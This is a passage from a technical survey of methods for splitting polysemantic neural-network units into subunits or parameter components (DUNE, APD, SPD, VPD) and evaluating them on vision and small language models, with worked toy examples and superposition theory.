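For each token, DUNE calculates a contribution vector and scales it to length 1, so that only the relative contributions matter. Without this step, clustering may only separate strong responses from weak ones, as can happen in *PURE*. If terriers and cylinders both excite only connection 2 of the three-connection unit, every scaled vector is $(0, 1, 0)$, so clustering cannot separate the two categories.

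HDBSCAN then looks for clusters of at least 1,000 tokens among the scaled vectors. DUNE averages the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to the clearest members, and scales the average to a length of 1.

The last step divides the weights. Let $r_j$ and $r'_j$ be the values for connection $j$ in the averages of two clusters. The first cluster's subunit gets the whole weight if

$$\rho\,|r_j| > |r'_j|,$$

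where the margin $\rho$ is a number up to 1. The second subunit gets it if the reverse holds, and otherwise each gets half. With more clusters, several of them can win a connection jointly and divide its weight equally. DUNE divides the unit's constant among the subunits too. It tries 20 margins from 0.05 to 1 and keeps the one for which each subunit responds most strongly to its own cluster compared with the other subunits.

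In the three-connection unit, scaling changes the terrier's contributions from $(4, 0, 1)$ to about $(0.97, 0, 0.24)$ and the cylinder's from $(0, 4.5, 1)$ to about $(0, 0.98, 0.22)$. With a margin of 0.5, the terrier subunit gets connection 1 and the cylinder subunit gets connection 2. Both get connection 3, because the cylinder's 0.22 is more than half of the terrier's 0.24.

| Subunit | Weights | Response to terrier | Response to cylinder |
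|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | (2, 0, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Cylinder | (0, 3, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Sum | (2, 3, 1) | 5 | 5.5 |

The sums match the original activations, without the residual channel that Hesse and colleagues needed.

DUNE also differs in comparing absolute values, so an inhibitory connection goes to the category that it inhibits. This changes the outcome for the hypothetical unit with eight connections, which the rule of Hesse and colleagues would split perfectly even though clocks and cauliflower excite mostly the same inputs. On the clock, with a margin of 0.8, DUNE's clock subunit has an activation of $9 - 6 = 3$ and its cauliflower subunit has an activation of 6. No other margin makes the clock subunit the more active of the two. DUNE is therefore less likely to produce a split that is clean only because inhibition cancels shared excitation.

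### An exact sum is always possible

The subunits add up to the original unit because their weights add up to its weights, which would also be true if DUNE had divided the weights at random. For example, the unit that detects a single property $s$ computes $\max(0,\ 3s - 1)$. Two subunits that each compute $1.5s - 0.5$ can replace the sum inside the brackets. They add up to $3s - 1$ for every input, but they are identical, and neither separates cats from cars.

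Any unit, even one with only one mechanism, can therefore be written as an exact sum of any number of subunits. Exactness is useful to people who want to keep using the network, because they can inspect the subunits without making its predictions worse. But it isn't evidence that the subunits correspond to separate mechanisms.

In research on decomposing a whole network's weights, the exact sum is one requirement among several. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains its parts to add up to the original weights, and also trains them so that the network needs as few as possible to compute its output on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses separate training terms for "parameter-faithfulness" and "mechanistic faithfulness", and adds others for minimality and simplicity. DUNE guarantees only that the weights add up, so the evidence for separate mechanisms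 has to come from how the subunits behave.

### Coherence and predictability

Bağcı and colleagues use two main measures of whether a subunit has a single meaning. For the coherence score, or C-Score, they take the 100 validation images that activate a subunit most, and for each image they record the network's own representation at the position where the subunit peaks. The score is the average similarity between these representations, with more weight on images that excite the subunit more strongly:

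$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the representation for image $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a unit's top images are half dogs and half violins, all with equal weights. If the similarity is 0.7 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, the unit scores about 0.40, and a subunit for dogs alone would score 0.70.

In the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, the average C-Score rises from 36.2% for the original units to 64.85% for the subunits. The measure somewhat favours DUNE, because it compares images in the representation of the layer that DUNE divided. That representation depends on the same inputs as the contribution vectors, so tokens with similar vectors tend to have similar representations. Bağcı and colleagues also clustered the layer's activations directly and used the cluster centres as new features. As they expected, this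 gave a higher C-Score, about 80%, but it did worse than DUNE on their second measure.

The second measure, SIM@1, follows Oikarinen and Weng and covers the full range of activations. For each subunit, it selects the one concept that best explains the activations, then uses a separate vision model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in new images. The score is the correlation between the activations predicted from these estimates and the actual ones. It rises from 10.49% to 34.09%. This is a large improvement, but for a subunit with a correlation of 0.34, the concept still accounts for only about 12% of the variation in its activation.

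The polysemanticity score that Dreyer and colleagues introduced also improves, from 23.45% to 15.07%. It uses CLIP to measure similarity, so it doesn't rely on DINOv2's own representation as the C-Score does.

A subunit can have a high C-Score and still respond to other categories. The earlier unit computes $\max(0,\ 2s + w + h - 1)$, where $s$ is a property common to cats and cars. DUNE would halve the weight on $s$ and give the whisker and headlight connections to separate subunits. The cat subunit would then activate at 1.5 on a cat and 0.5 on a car. Cats would fill its list of top images and give it a high C-Score, although its response to cars would still be a third of its response to cats. Hesse and colleagues reported each new channel's remaining response to the other class, and the same measurement for DUNE would show how complete its splits are.

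A test of the margin gives better evidence. In a smaller run that used the top 60,000 tokens per unit, Bağcı and colleagues fixed one margin for all units instead of choosing one for each. With a margin of 0.05, a subunit gets sole use of a connection only if its cluster's value is more than 20 times the other cluster's. The C-Score was still 64.03%, slightly higher than the 61.86% with a margin of 0.95. So the gain in coherence doesn't depend on assigning inputs to one subunit when two clusters use them almost equally. The units in this layer seem to have many inputs that matter for one group of images and hardly at all for another, as the separate-computation account predicts.

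### Dividing the weights at random

The scores might improve simply because there are more subunits. To test this, Bağcı and colleagues divided each unit's weights into random groups, without using the contribution vectors.

| | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2% | 10.49% |
| Random groups of weights | 35.71% | 13.42% |
| DUNE | 64.85% | 34.09% |

Random groups add up to the original unit as exactly as DUNE's subunits do, but they leave the C-Score almost unchanged and account for only about an eighth of the gain in SIM@1. The rest of the gain must therefore come from how DUNE groups the inputs. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that DUNE's groups are meaningful.

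However, the random-group control shows only that the inputs are organised by what is in the image, not that the original unit responds to unrelated things. DUNE would also beat random groups on a dog-head detector with separate inputs for heads facing left and right, because random groups would mix the two poses.

The random-split control for conv5:9 shuffles the images, but this one shuffles the weights and skips the clustering. A more demanding test would apply DUNE to units that people agree have one meaning, such as a detector for dogs' heads, and measure how much their coherence rises. If it rises as much as it does for units that respond to both dogs and violins, greater coherence is weak evidence that a unit was polysemantic.

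### The number of subunits

In the run with 60,000 tokens per unit, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units and left the other 95 whole. The split units had between four and five subunits on average. The procedure never checks whether the groups are unrelated, so this result doesn't show that 88% of the units are polysemantic.

Bağcı and colleagues show examples with anything from one to eight subunits, and describe the number as something that HDBSCAN discovers from how many concepts drive the unit. But the number also depends heavily on the settings:

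| Tokens per unit | Minimum cluster size | Average subunits per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 3.96 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.41 |

All three rows use the same network and layer. A wider range of activations may well include more concepts, which would explain part of the increase from the first row to the second, but only the minimum cluster size changes between the second and third rows. The researchers adjusted these two settings to get about as many subunits as the methods they compare DUNE with, so the average number of subunits is partly their choice.

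They also tried k-means on the contribution vectors, with eight subunits per unit. The C-Score fell to 52.67%, which suggests that HDBSCAN's groups are better in some respects. But SIM@1 was slightly higher, at 35.56%. If the units really had very different numbers of concepts and HDBSCAN's counts were correct, dividing every unit into eight should have made the activations harder to predict.

Changing the clustering settings can also improve one measure while lowering the other. In the runs with about four subunits per unit, compressing the vectors with UMAP before clustering raised SIM@1 from 28.64% to 39.18% but lowered the C-Score from 62.72% to 54.24%. Neither measure is clearly the right one to maximise, so the data do not determine where one subunit should end and the next begin.

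Bağcı and colleagues also report that DUNE is stable. They ran each method three times and measured how similar the resulting directions were. DUNE scored 91.66%, and the most stable sparse autoencoder scored 86.85%. The test was easier for DUNE, which has no random starting values and received identical data each time, whereas the autoencoders started from different random values in each run. DUNE's results varied only because of small numerical differences in the clustering software, and even these could change the number of subunits for a unit. A more useful test of stability would sample new photographs and check whether each unit divides into the same categories.

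### Removing subunits from a captioning model

If a subunit carries only one concept, removing it should affect that concept and no others. Bağcı and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions for images. They split a layer in the model's image-processing part into subunits, then looked for the subunits that push the model towards answering "yes" to a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" They set those subunits to zero and asked for a new caption. The test covered 2,955 image-concept pairs.

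Setting every supporting subunit to zero removed the concept from 69.14% of captions, while 56.25% of the other objects in the original captions remained. Doing the same with whole units removed the concept from only 18.88% of captions, though 77.65% of the other objects remained.

The comparison is fairer when both methods remove the concept about equally often, and on that basis subunits allow more precise changes than whole units do. With a smaller selection of subunits, DUNE removed the concept from 54.11% of captions and kept 66.99% of the other objects. Bağcı and colleagues had to push whole units to large negative values to reach a similar rate, 55.40%, and only 41.27% of the other objects remained.

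This doesn't establish that each subunit corresponds to a concept. Smaller pieces can be selected more precisely even if the division is arbitrary. Suppose one set of a unit's inputs adds 5 to the evidence for a dog and another set subtracts 4. Setting the whole unit to zero removes a net 1, while setting only the first piece to zero removes 5. The test doesn't compare this division of the weights with a random one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having smaller pieces.

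### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activations only approximately. On DINOv2-B/14, Matching Pursuit had the highest C-Score of the autoencoders, 56.92%, and reproduced about 90% of the variation in the layer's activations. Replacing the layer's output with this reconstruction reduced image classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.86%. DUNE had a higher C-Score and left the accuracy unchanged.

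In the runs with about four subunits per unit, DUNE was worse than all four autoencoders in the comparison at predicting activations from a concept. Its SIM@1 was 28.64%, while the best autoencoder reached 40.40%. In the runs with about eleven subunits per unit, DUNE was better than all four.

DUNE's result was weakest on ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network. The C-Score rose from 9.94% to 32.66%, but SIM@1 barely changed, from 18.2% to 18.53%, while the best autoencoder reached 32.97%. At least in the layer tested, DUNE made the units' top images much more alike without making the full range of their activations easier to explain. This matters because the earlier splits by category were all in convolutional networks.

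Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, point out that autoencoders which reconstruct their input accurately from few features often fail to learn monosemantic ones. DUNE avoids part of this tradeoff by not limiting how many subunits are active at once. Most of the autoencoders in the comparison aim for 20 active features per token, while DUNE produces about 6,000 subunits for the layer, nearly all of which can have some activation on any token. For explaining a single prediction, 20 imperfect features may be easier to work with.

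DUNE also divides each unit separately, so subunits of different units may respond to the same concept, as Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge, whereas an autoencoder learns one set of features for the whole layer. DUNE is the more direct way to study what a particular unit does, but it does not produce a single list of the layer's concepts.

### Language models

Bağcı and colleagues applied the same procedure to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. These runs produced more than 25 subunits per unit, several times as many as in the vision experiments.

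They used four measures. AutoInterp has a language model describe a unit from example passages, then tests whether the description predicts activity on new ones. Intruder tests whether a language model can pick out the passage that doesn't belong with four others that activate the unit. Embedding tests whether a separate text model can distinguish activating passages from others. Simulation tests whether a description predicts how strongly the unit responds. The table compares DUNE with one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, in layer 16 of Gemma and layer 21 of Qwen.

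| | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original units | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma, DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma, autoencoder | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, original units | 64.5 | 21.6 | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, DUNE | 74.4 | 22.6 | 68.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen, autoencoder | 73.2 | 25.4 | 59.1 | 1.8 |

DUNE leaves both models' predictions unchanged, and its subunits are easier to describe than the original units. On Gemma, however, the autoencoder does better on three of the four measures. On Qwen, DUNE beats the same autoencoder on three, but the Matching Pursuit autoencoder beats DUNE on AutoInterp, Intruder and Simulation. The Intruder results are especially weak. DUNE scores 20.8% on Gemma, and a judge guessing among five passages would score 20%.

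The scores improve a lot when the tests count only strong activations. If a passage must reach 75% of a subunit's maximum, the Intruder score on Gemma rises to 38.3%, against 42.63% for the BatchTopK autoencoder. With a threshold of 25%, DUNE's AutoInterp score is 85.5%, the highest of any method at that threshold. So a subunit's strongest activations often have a common theme, but its weak ones mostly don't. The tests didn't include a random division of the weights, which would have been a useful comparison because there were 25 times as many subunits as units.

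Neuron 543 in Gemma's layer 16 shows how hard the splits are to interpret. AutoInterp described it as responding to "mathematical limits and infinity". That description scored 0.93, so the neuron looks close to monosemantic by this measure. But DUNE split it into 24 subunits, the same number as neuron 139, whose description scored only 0.64.

AutoInterp evaluated six of neuron 543's subunits. One responds to mathematical notation, one to wails and other sounds of distress, and the other four to sports statistics, measurements, definitions in computer code, and copyright notices, respectively. The high score for the whole neuron may be misleading, since the passages that activate it also include one about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and one about the federal no-fly list. The subunits' themes may be misleading too, because a passage can activate a subunit without activating the neuron.

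For example, the three-connection unit could have a fourth connection, with a weight of $-4$, that neither terriers nor cylinders excite. The two subunits share this connection, so each gets a weight of $-2$. An input of $(2, 0, 0, 1)$ then gives an activation of $4 - 2 = 2$ in the terrier subunit and $-2$ in the cylinder subunit. An image that produces this input could appear among the terrier subunit's top examples even though the complete unit's activation is 0.

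One could check neuron 543 by measuring its total activation on the passages that excite each subunit. If the neuron responds strongly to copyright notices and wails, it is polysemantic and AutoInterp's description is wrong. If it doesn't, those subunits are pieces of the calculation that the rest of the neuron cancels out, and they shouldn't count as categories of the neuron.

### Units that stay whole

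Bağcı and colleagues describe neuron 37 of DINOv2-B/14 as "already-monosemantic" because HDBSCAN finds only one cluster. This is a reasonable guess, but a polysemantic unit could also produce a single cluster. With 60,000 tokens and a minimum cluster size of 1,000, a concept that accounts for less than one token in 60 can't form its own cluster. HDBSCAN may also find no gap between concepts that blend gradually into one another. And because DUNE looks only one layer back, it can't separate signals that merged earlier in the network.

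DUNE cannot detect units that violate its assumption that distinct concepts use distinct upstream circuits. If a unit responded to two unrelated concepts through the same inputs, DUNE would find one cluster, leave the unit whole and count it as monosemantic. The definition that Hesse and colleagues used has the same drawback.

The 95 unsplit units are a good place to look for such a unit. Researchers could examine each unit's top images, or use the score from Dreyer and colleagues, to find units whose images form two distinct groups. Repeating the clustering with more tokens and smaller clusters would identify those that DUNE had merely failed to resolve. If any still did not split, researchers could extract a subcircuit for each group through several layers, as Hamblin and colleagues did for conv5:9.

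## Small constructed networks in which the right split is known

Nobody knows whether the units DUNE left whole have only one function or whether the method missed a split. Researchers choose the computations or the training task of a small constructed network, so they can see what mistakes each splitting method makes.

### A split that whole connections cannot make

An invented unit receives input from two other units, each through a connection with a weight of 1, and has no bias term. The two input units have activations of $(1, 2)$ when concept A is present and $(2, 1)$ when concept B is present. The unit's activation is 3 in both cases.

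| Connections kept | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| First only | 1 | 2 |
| Second only | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Preserving the full response to A requires keeping both connections, which also preserves the full response to B. Judged by these connections alone, the unit performs a single computation.

But one can also divide the weights themselves:

$$(1, 1) = (-1, 2) + (2, -1).$$

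The first part gives $-1 + 4 = 3$ on A and $-2 + 2 = 0$ on B. The second gives 0 on A and 3 on B. So the unit separates perfectly into parts whose weights add up to the original weights.

The methods that compare contribution vectors would miss this split too. Because both weights are 1, the contribution vectors are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, Hesse and colleagues' rule would treat the unit as having one concept. DUNE gives a subunit all, half or none of a weight, but never a weight of the opposite sign. Its best split here gives each subunit one connection, so each subunit still has a response of 2 to one concept and 1 to the other.

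Whether A and B have anything in common depends on earlier layers. Suppose the layer before the two intermediate units contains a detector $a$ for A and a detector $b$ for B, and the intermediate units compute $a + 2b$ and $2a + b$. The final unit then receives $3a + 3b$. Because the detectors are separate, pruning through several layers would find this split by cutting the connections from $b$. In a real network, though, $a$ and $b$ may be overlapping directions rather than units, and going back another layer might not help.

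Alternatively, the two intermediate units might measure curvature and stripes. Things of kind A have more stripes, things of kind B have more curvature, and the final unit responds to the total. A and B would then share both properties, though the numbers in the last layer would be exactly the same. So whether the weights in that layer can be split doesn't prove whether the categories share a property.

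### Why free division is too easy

The parts $(-1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ were possible because the weights could take any size and sign. That freedom is enough to separate almost any two inputs. Let $u$ and $v$ be the upstream activations on two inputs, and $w$ the unit's weights. One wants a part $p$ such that

$$p \cdot u = w \cdot u \quad \text{and} \quad p \cdot v = 0.$$

The remaining part, $w - p$, then gives 0 on $u$ and the full response on $v$. These two linear equations always have a solution if $u$ and $v$ are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other.

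Two pictures of the same terrier will usually meet this condition. Suppose they give upstream activations of $(2, 1)$ and $(2.1, 1)$. A unit with weights $(1, 1)$ then has activations of 3 and 3.1. Its weights are exactly the sum of $(-30, 63)$ and $(31, -62)$. The first part gives 3 on the first picture and 0 on the second, while the second part gives 0 and 3.1, so the unit splits perfectly between two pictures of one dog.

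The large weights are a reason to doubt this split. A limit on their size would rule it out, but the size needed depends on how similar the two inputs are. Choosing a limit therefore means deciding in advance how different two inputs must be to count as separate.

New pictures are a better test, and they show that neither part detects anything about terriers. For a third picture of the terrier, with activations of $(2.05, 1)$, one part gives 1.5 and the other gives 1.55. For a fourth, with activations of $(1.9, 1)$, they give 6 and $-3.1$.

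The problem grows with the number of inputs, because a unit with $n$ inputs can have a separate part for each of up to $n$ linearly independent pictures. The DINOv2 units have 3,072 inputs, so free division could almost certainly separate two random halves of a set of 300 photographs perfectly. It would fail the random-split control, and only testing on other photographs would show that the separation was spurious.

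A method that only keeps or removes whole connections misses real splits, while one that can divide connections freely produces false ones. A useful method has to allow $(-1, 2)$ but have some basis for rejecting $(-30, 63)$.

### Five concepts in two units

Superposition makes cases like the $(1, 1)$ unit likely, because it gives concepts overlapping directions. In the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced, a network receives a list of concept strengths $x$, compresses it into a smaller middle layer, and tries to restore the list:

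$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the middle layer stores one concept. With five concepts and two middle units, the columns can point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose the columns have length 1 and point 72° apart. If only the first concept is present, the five sums before the constant are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A constant of −0.31 removes the two small false signals, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. The first output is then 0.69, which slightly longer columns would bring back to 1. The arrangement works only because pairs such as the first and third concepts rarely occur together. When they do, the only positive output is for the second concept, which is absent.

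Both middle units are polysemantic, but they are easy to split because each concept arrives through its own connection. Splitting is harder in the next layer, where a unit that should respond to the first two concepts has to receive both through the same two connections, as the $(1, 1)$ unit does.

### Many computations on the same weights

This toy model does little besides store and retrieve, whereas Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a layer that computes more new concepts than it has units. Its inputs are $m$ features that are either present or absent, and it must detect every pair that occurs together. The layer could use one unit for each pair, computing $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but 100 features would require 4,950 units.

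Instead, they connect each unit to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1, so a unit is active whenever at least two of its features are present. Averaging the activations of all the units connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present. Other features sometimes interfere, but the averaging keeps the error small if few are present at once. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many features occur together, the number of units needed grows only as a power of $\log m$.

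The input features can also be in superposition. The theorem for that case requires about $\sqrt{m}$ units, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the abstract gives a larger figure, $m^{2/3}$.

A single unit of this kind is awkward for the idea of one subcircuit per category. Suppose it has four inputs and computes

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 1).$$

The unit has four connections, and six different pairs of inputs activate it. If one keeps only the first two connections, the unit responds to that pair and to none of the other five. Pruning can isolate each of the other pairs in the same way, so it yields six perfect subcircuits.

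No division of the weights can match this, even an unconstrained one. The pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} contain the same four inputs as the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so any part that is a weighted sum plus a constant must give the same total for the first two pairs as for the second two. But a part for {1, 2} alone would have to give a total of 1 for the first two and 0 for the second two. Pruning succeeds because the ReLU is applied after the cut, whereas the parts have to add up before the ReLU is applied.

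The unit only checks whether at least two of its inputs are present, so the six subcircuits are not six mechanisms. The signal for a particular pair exists in the average over many units, so looking for it inside one unit is probably a mistake.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that one can read off every pair, with a small error, from an untrained layer with random weights if the layer is wide enough. The calculation adds the activations of units where the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ. So being able to extract a concept from a layer does not show that the network learned a mechanism for it.

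*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons to compute $m'$ features, if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. So the number of features that $n$ neurons can compute grows no faster than about $n^2$, while the number they can store may grow exponentially. Detecting every pair takes far fewer neurons than this bound, presumably because it is one fixed task, whereas the weights of a network that computes an arbitrary list of functions have to encode the list.

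These constructions are harder to extend to several layers because errors accumulate. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) found that errors grew too fast in their earlier scheme for combining many small networks into one large one, and corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. In the new version, each small network, or circuit, uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* attributes most of the remaining error to active circuits leaking into inactive ones. According to a comment on a later post, *Rotations in Superposition*, the error calculations assume that no two circuits share more than one neuron.

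Circuits that share few connections may be easy to separate by pruning, even if every unit is polysemantic. For example, one can place seven circuits of three units each on seven units so that any two circuits share exactly one unit. Each unit then belongs to three circuits. But if each circuit keeps the same positions in the next layer, most connections belong to only one circuit, because only those that link a position to itself are shared.

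Trained networks may not divide this cleanly into circuits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a small model of the task of detecting every pair. It also distinguishes between a network having too few dimensions to keep its concepts apart and having too few weights and nonlinear units to compute everything separately. If circuits are dense because the network has too few weights and nonlinear units, cutting a connection affects many circuits at once.

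### Dividing a whole network into components

Since a computation can be spread over many units, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the weights of the whole network. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. APD trains the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed to reproduce the output on any one input.

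"Simple" here means that a component's weight matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and sends it to its outputs in fixed proportions. The weights can be negative, so $(-1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ are possible components.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. The user must choose that number in advance, and the results depend heavily on it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) removes this choice. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one components and trains small auxiliary networks to predict how necessary each component is on a given input, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each component by a random number between $g$ and 1, and trains the components and auxiliary networks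 together so that the output stays the same. Removing any amount of a component with $g = 0$, in any combination with the others, must therefore leave the output unchanged.

This condition rules out splits that rely on cancellation. In the hypothetical clock-and-cauliflower unit, the clock channel drops three connections that each contribute 2 on a clock and one that contributes −6. Dropping all four leaves the activation at 9, but dropping only the −6 connection raises it to 15. Under SPD's condition, all four count as necessary, so the clock channel isn't a valid component.

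The test also rules out an extreme form of free splitting that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes. For every training input, one could construct a component that produces the right output by itself, then add a final component to make the sum correct. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This decomposition fails the test because leaving some of the other components switched on would generally change the output.

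The two-photograph split passes on those two photographs because each part outputs exactly 0 on the other part's photograph. But it is wasteful on other pictures of the terrier, which need both parts. Across 1,000 pictures of the terrier, including the original two, the undivided unit uses one component per picture, while the divided unit uses two on 998 of them.

For concepts A and B, however, the requirement to use few components doesn't favour the right split, because each input needs one component whether or not the $(1, 1)$ unit is divided. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a theoretical example of the same problem, with 64 circuits packed into layers of 21 units. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix, so nothing in the method favours separating them.

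Its solution is an extra penalty. If a component is fully necessary on $n$ inputs, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1 + n)$, which grows slightly faster than $n$. The totals for the two invented cases are:

| Inputs | Undivided | Divided in two |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of A and 500 of B | 9,967 | 8,969 |
| 1,000 pictures of one terrier | 9,967 | 19,912 |

The penalty is lower when the first unit is divided and the second is left whole, which is correct in both cases. It would also favour dividing a dog-head unit into left-facing and right-facing parts if each head needed only one of them, because none of these conditions measures whether two concepts are related.

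### Recovering the known answer

In the toy model with a compressed middle layer, each column of $W$ matters only when its concept is present, so the right components are the individual columns. The table shows how closely the components matched the columns in direction (as an average cosine) and in length (as a ratio). Both values are 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
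|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 concepts in 2 units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 concepts in 10 units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the directions almost exactly. APD makes the components about 7–11% too short, and Braun and colleagues describe its training on the smaller model as brittle.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Each concept has its own input and a column of $W$ consists of whole connections, so one could separate the columns just by removing connections. The test shows that the methods can find the right division among many possible ones, but not that they can find a split like $(-1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$.

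A variation tests for the opposite mistake, splitting something that should stay whole. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) describes the same toy models with an identity matrix added in the middle, which passes every activation on unchanged. This matrix does the same thing for all concepts, so a method shouldn't divide it by concept. In the smaller model, SPD had 20 components available for the matrix but used only two, the fewest rank-one matrices that can add up to it. SPD still found the five columns of $W$. APD failed on this model.

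A third network comes closer to the $(1, 1)$ unit. It must compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs, but has only 50 neurons with a ReLU. A fixed random matrix first spreads each input over 1,000 dimensions, so no input has its own connection to a neuron. The network uses several neurons for each function, which makes the neurons polysemantic but works better than devoting each neuron to one function and ignoring the other 50.

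Both methods split the neurons' incoming weights into one component per function. Each component closely matched how the original network used its neurons for that function. This is good evidence that a polysemantic neuron can be split by function even when selecting whole connections cannot separate the functions cleanly.

Braun and colleagues also tested the APD components by removing half of them at random. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. But some components were partly responsible for a second function, and removing them caused larger errors when that function was in use. This happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

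APD and SPD split the weights leading out of the neurons differently. APD found 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 that act together as a single component used for every function. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that a poor choice of the number of active components made APD's answer wrong, and points out that SPD reproduces the network more cleanly.

That may well be correct, but it means the right split was not fully known beforehand. According to the paper, its researchers were originally unsure which answer to expect. When SPD's penalty on necessary components is set too high, SPD too divides the outgoing weights into about one component per function. The output error then rises, which is a reason to prefer the undivided version. In a larger network, where some error is unavoidable, it would be harder to tell which version to prefer.

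### Larger models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, first applied SPD to a small transformer that must find an earlier copy of a symbol and repeat what came after it. A network with two attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, can do this in two steps, and SPD recovered both steps. Five of the six weight matrices it examined needed only one component each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the symbol to repeat, needed 11.

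They then decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Removing one or two of the resulting directions from the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. But it is easy to invent a split between only two sentences, as with the two photographs of the terrier. Christensen and Smith recognise a related danger, that training can write new computations into components the two sentences don't otherwise use, and they adjusted the training to discourage it. They also checked the removal on 100 other facts, which is better evidence that it was selective.

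In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In addition to random removals, its version, VPD, searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition against that removal. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 are necessary at any one position in a text.

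The number of components VPD uses appears to depend more on the model than on the settings. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components each time as the number available varied over an eightfold range. Transcoders, which replace a layer with a larger set of sparsely active units, used more units as more became available. The number of DUNE's subunits depended heavily on the clustering settings.

The components reproduce the model only approximately. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy) is 2.71, and it rises to 2.94 when only the necessary components remain, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The components also fail under longer searches for damaging combinations. The divergence between the two models' predictions rises from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160.

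So the condition meant to exclude invented splits holds for random removals and mild searches, but not in general. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness may be the wrong goal, since inactive circuits in superposition always leak a little and a thorough search can add up the leaks. It leaves open how much robustness is enough.

Even these components can be polysemantic. In some VPD decompositions, a component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its weighted sum of inputs was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The penalty on frequently used components is meant to separate such computations, but it isn't guaranteed to.

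The components also don't correspond to units. Many in the attention layers span several attention heads, the parts of a layer that researchers had usually studied one at a time. Rank-one components may also be fragments of a larger computation, so researchers have to group them. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups components from different layers by how often they are needed on the same inputs, and reports recovering the known circuits in synthetic models.

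Nobody appears to have tried any of this on conv5:9 or another polysemantic image filter, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists vision models as future work. Decomposing the sparse AlexNet would show whether the filter's responses to terriers and metal cylinders depend on different components, and nobody would have to sort the photographs into categories first.

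## Category circuits in AlexNet and the limits of circuit extraction

In an ordinary trained network nobody knows the right circuit beforehand, so researchers have to judge a circuit by how it behaves. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, did this for all 1,000 of AlexNet's output units, one per ImageNet category. They extracted a circuit for each unit by extending the method that had separated terriers from cylinders in conv5:9. Because each circuit belongs to a different unit, the results don't show a single unit being split by category. But at their best the circuits scored far higher than the complete network, which raises doubts about what an extracted circuit can show.

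### Substituting one output unit

AlexNet labels a photograph with the category whose output unit has the highest activation. To test a circuit for tabby cats, for example, the researchers replace the tabby unit's activation with the value the pruned circuit produces and leave the other 999 unchanged. If the circuit is good, the network should still label tabbies correctly.

Circuit substitution accuracy (CSA) is the share of tabby photographs that the network then labels as tabbies, minus the share of other photographs that it wrongly labels as tabbies. Without the subtraction, a circuit that activated very strongly on every photograph would get a perfect score.

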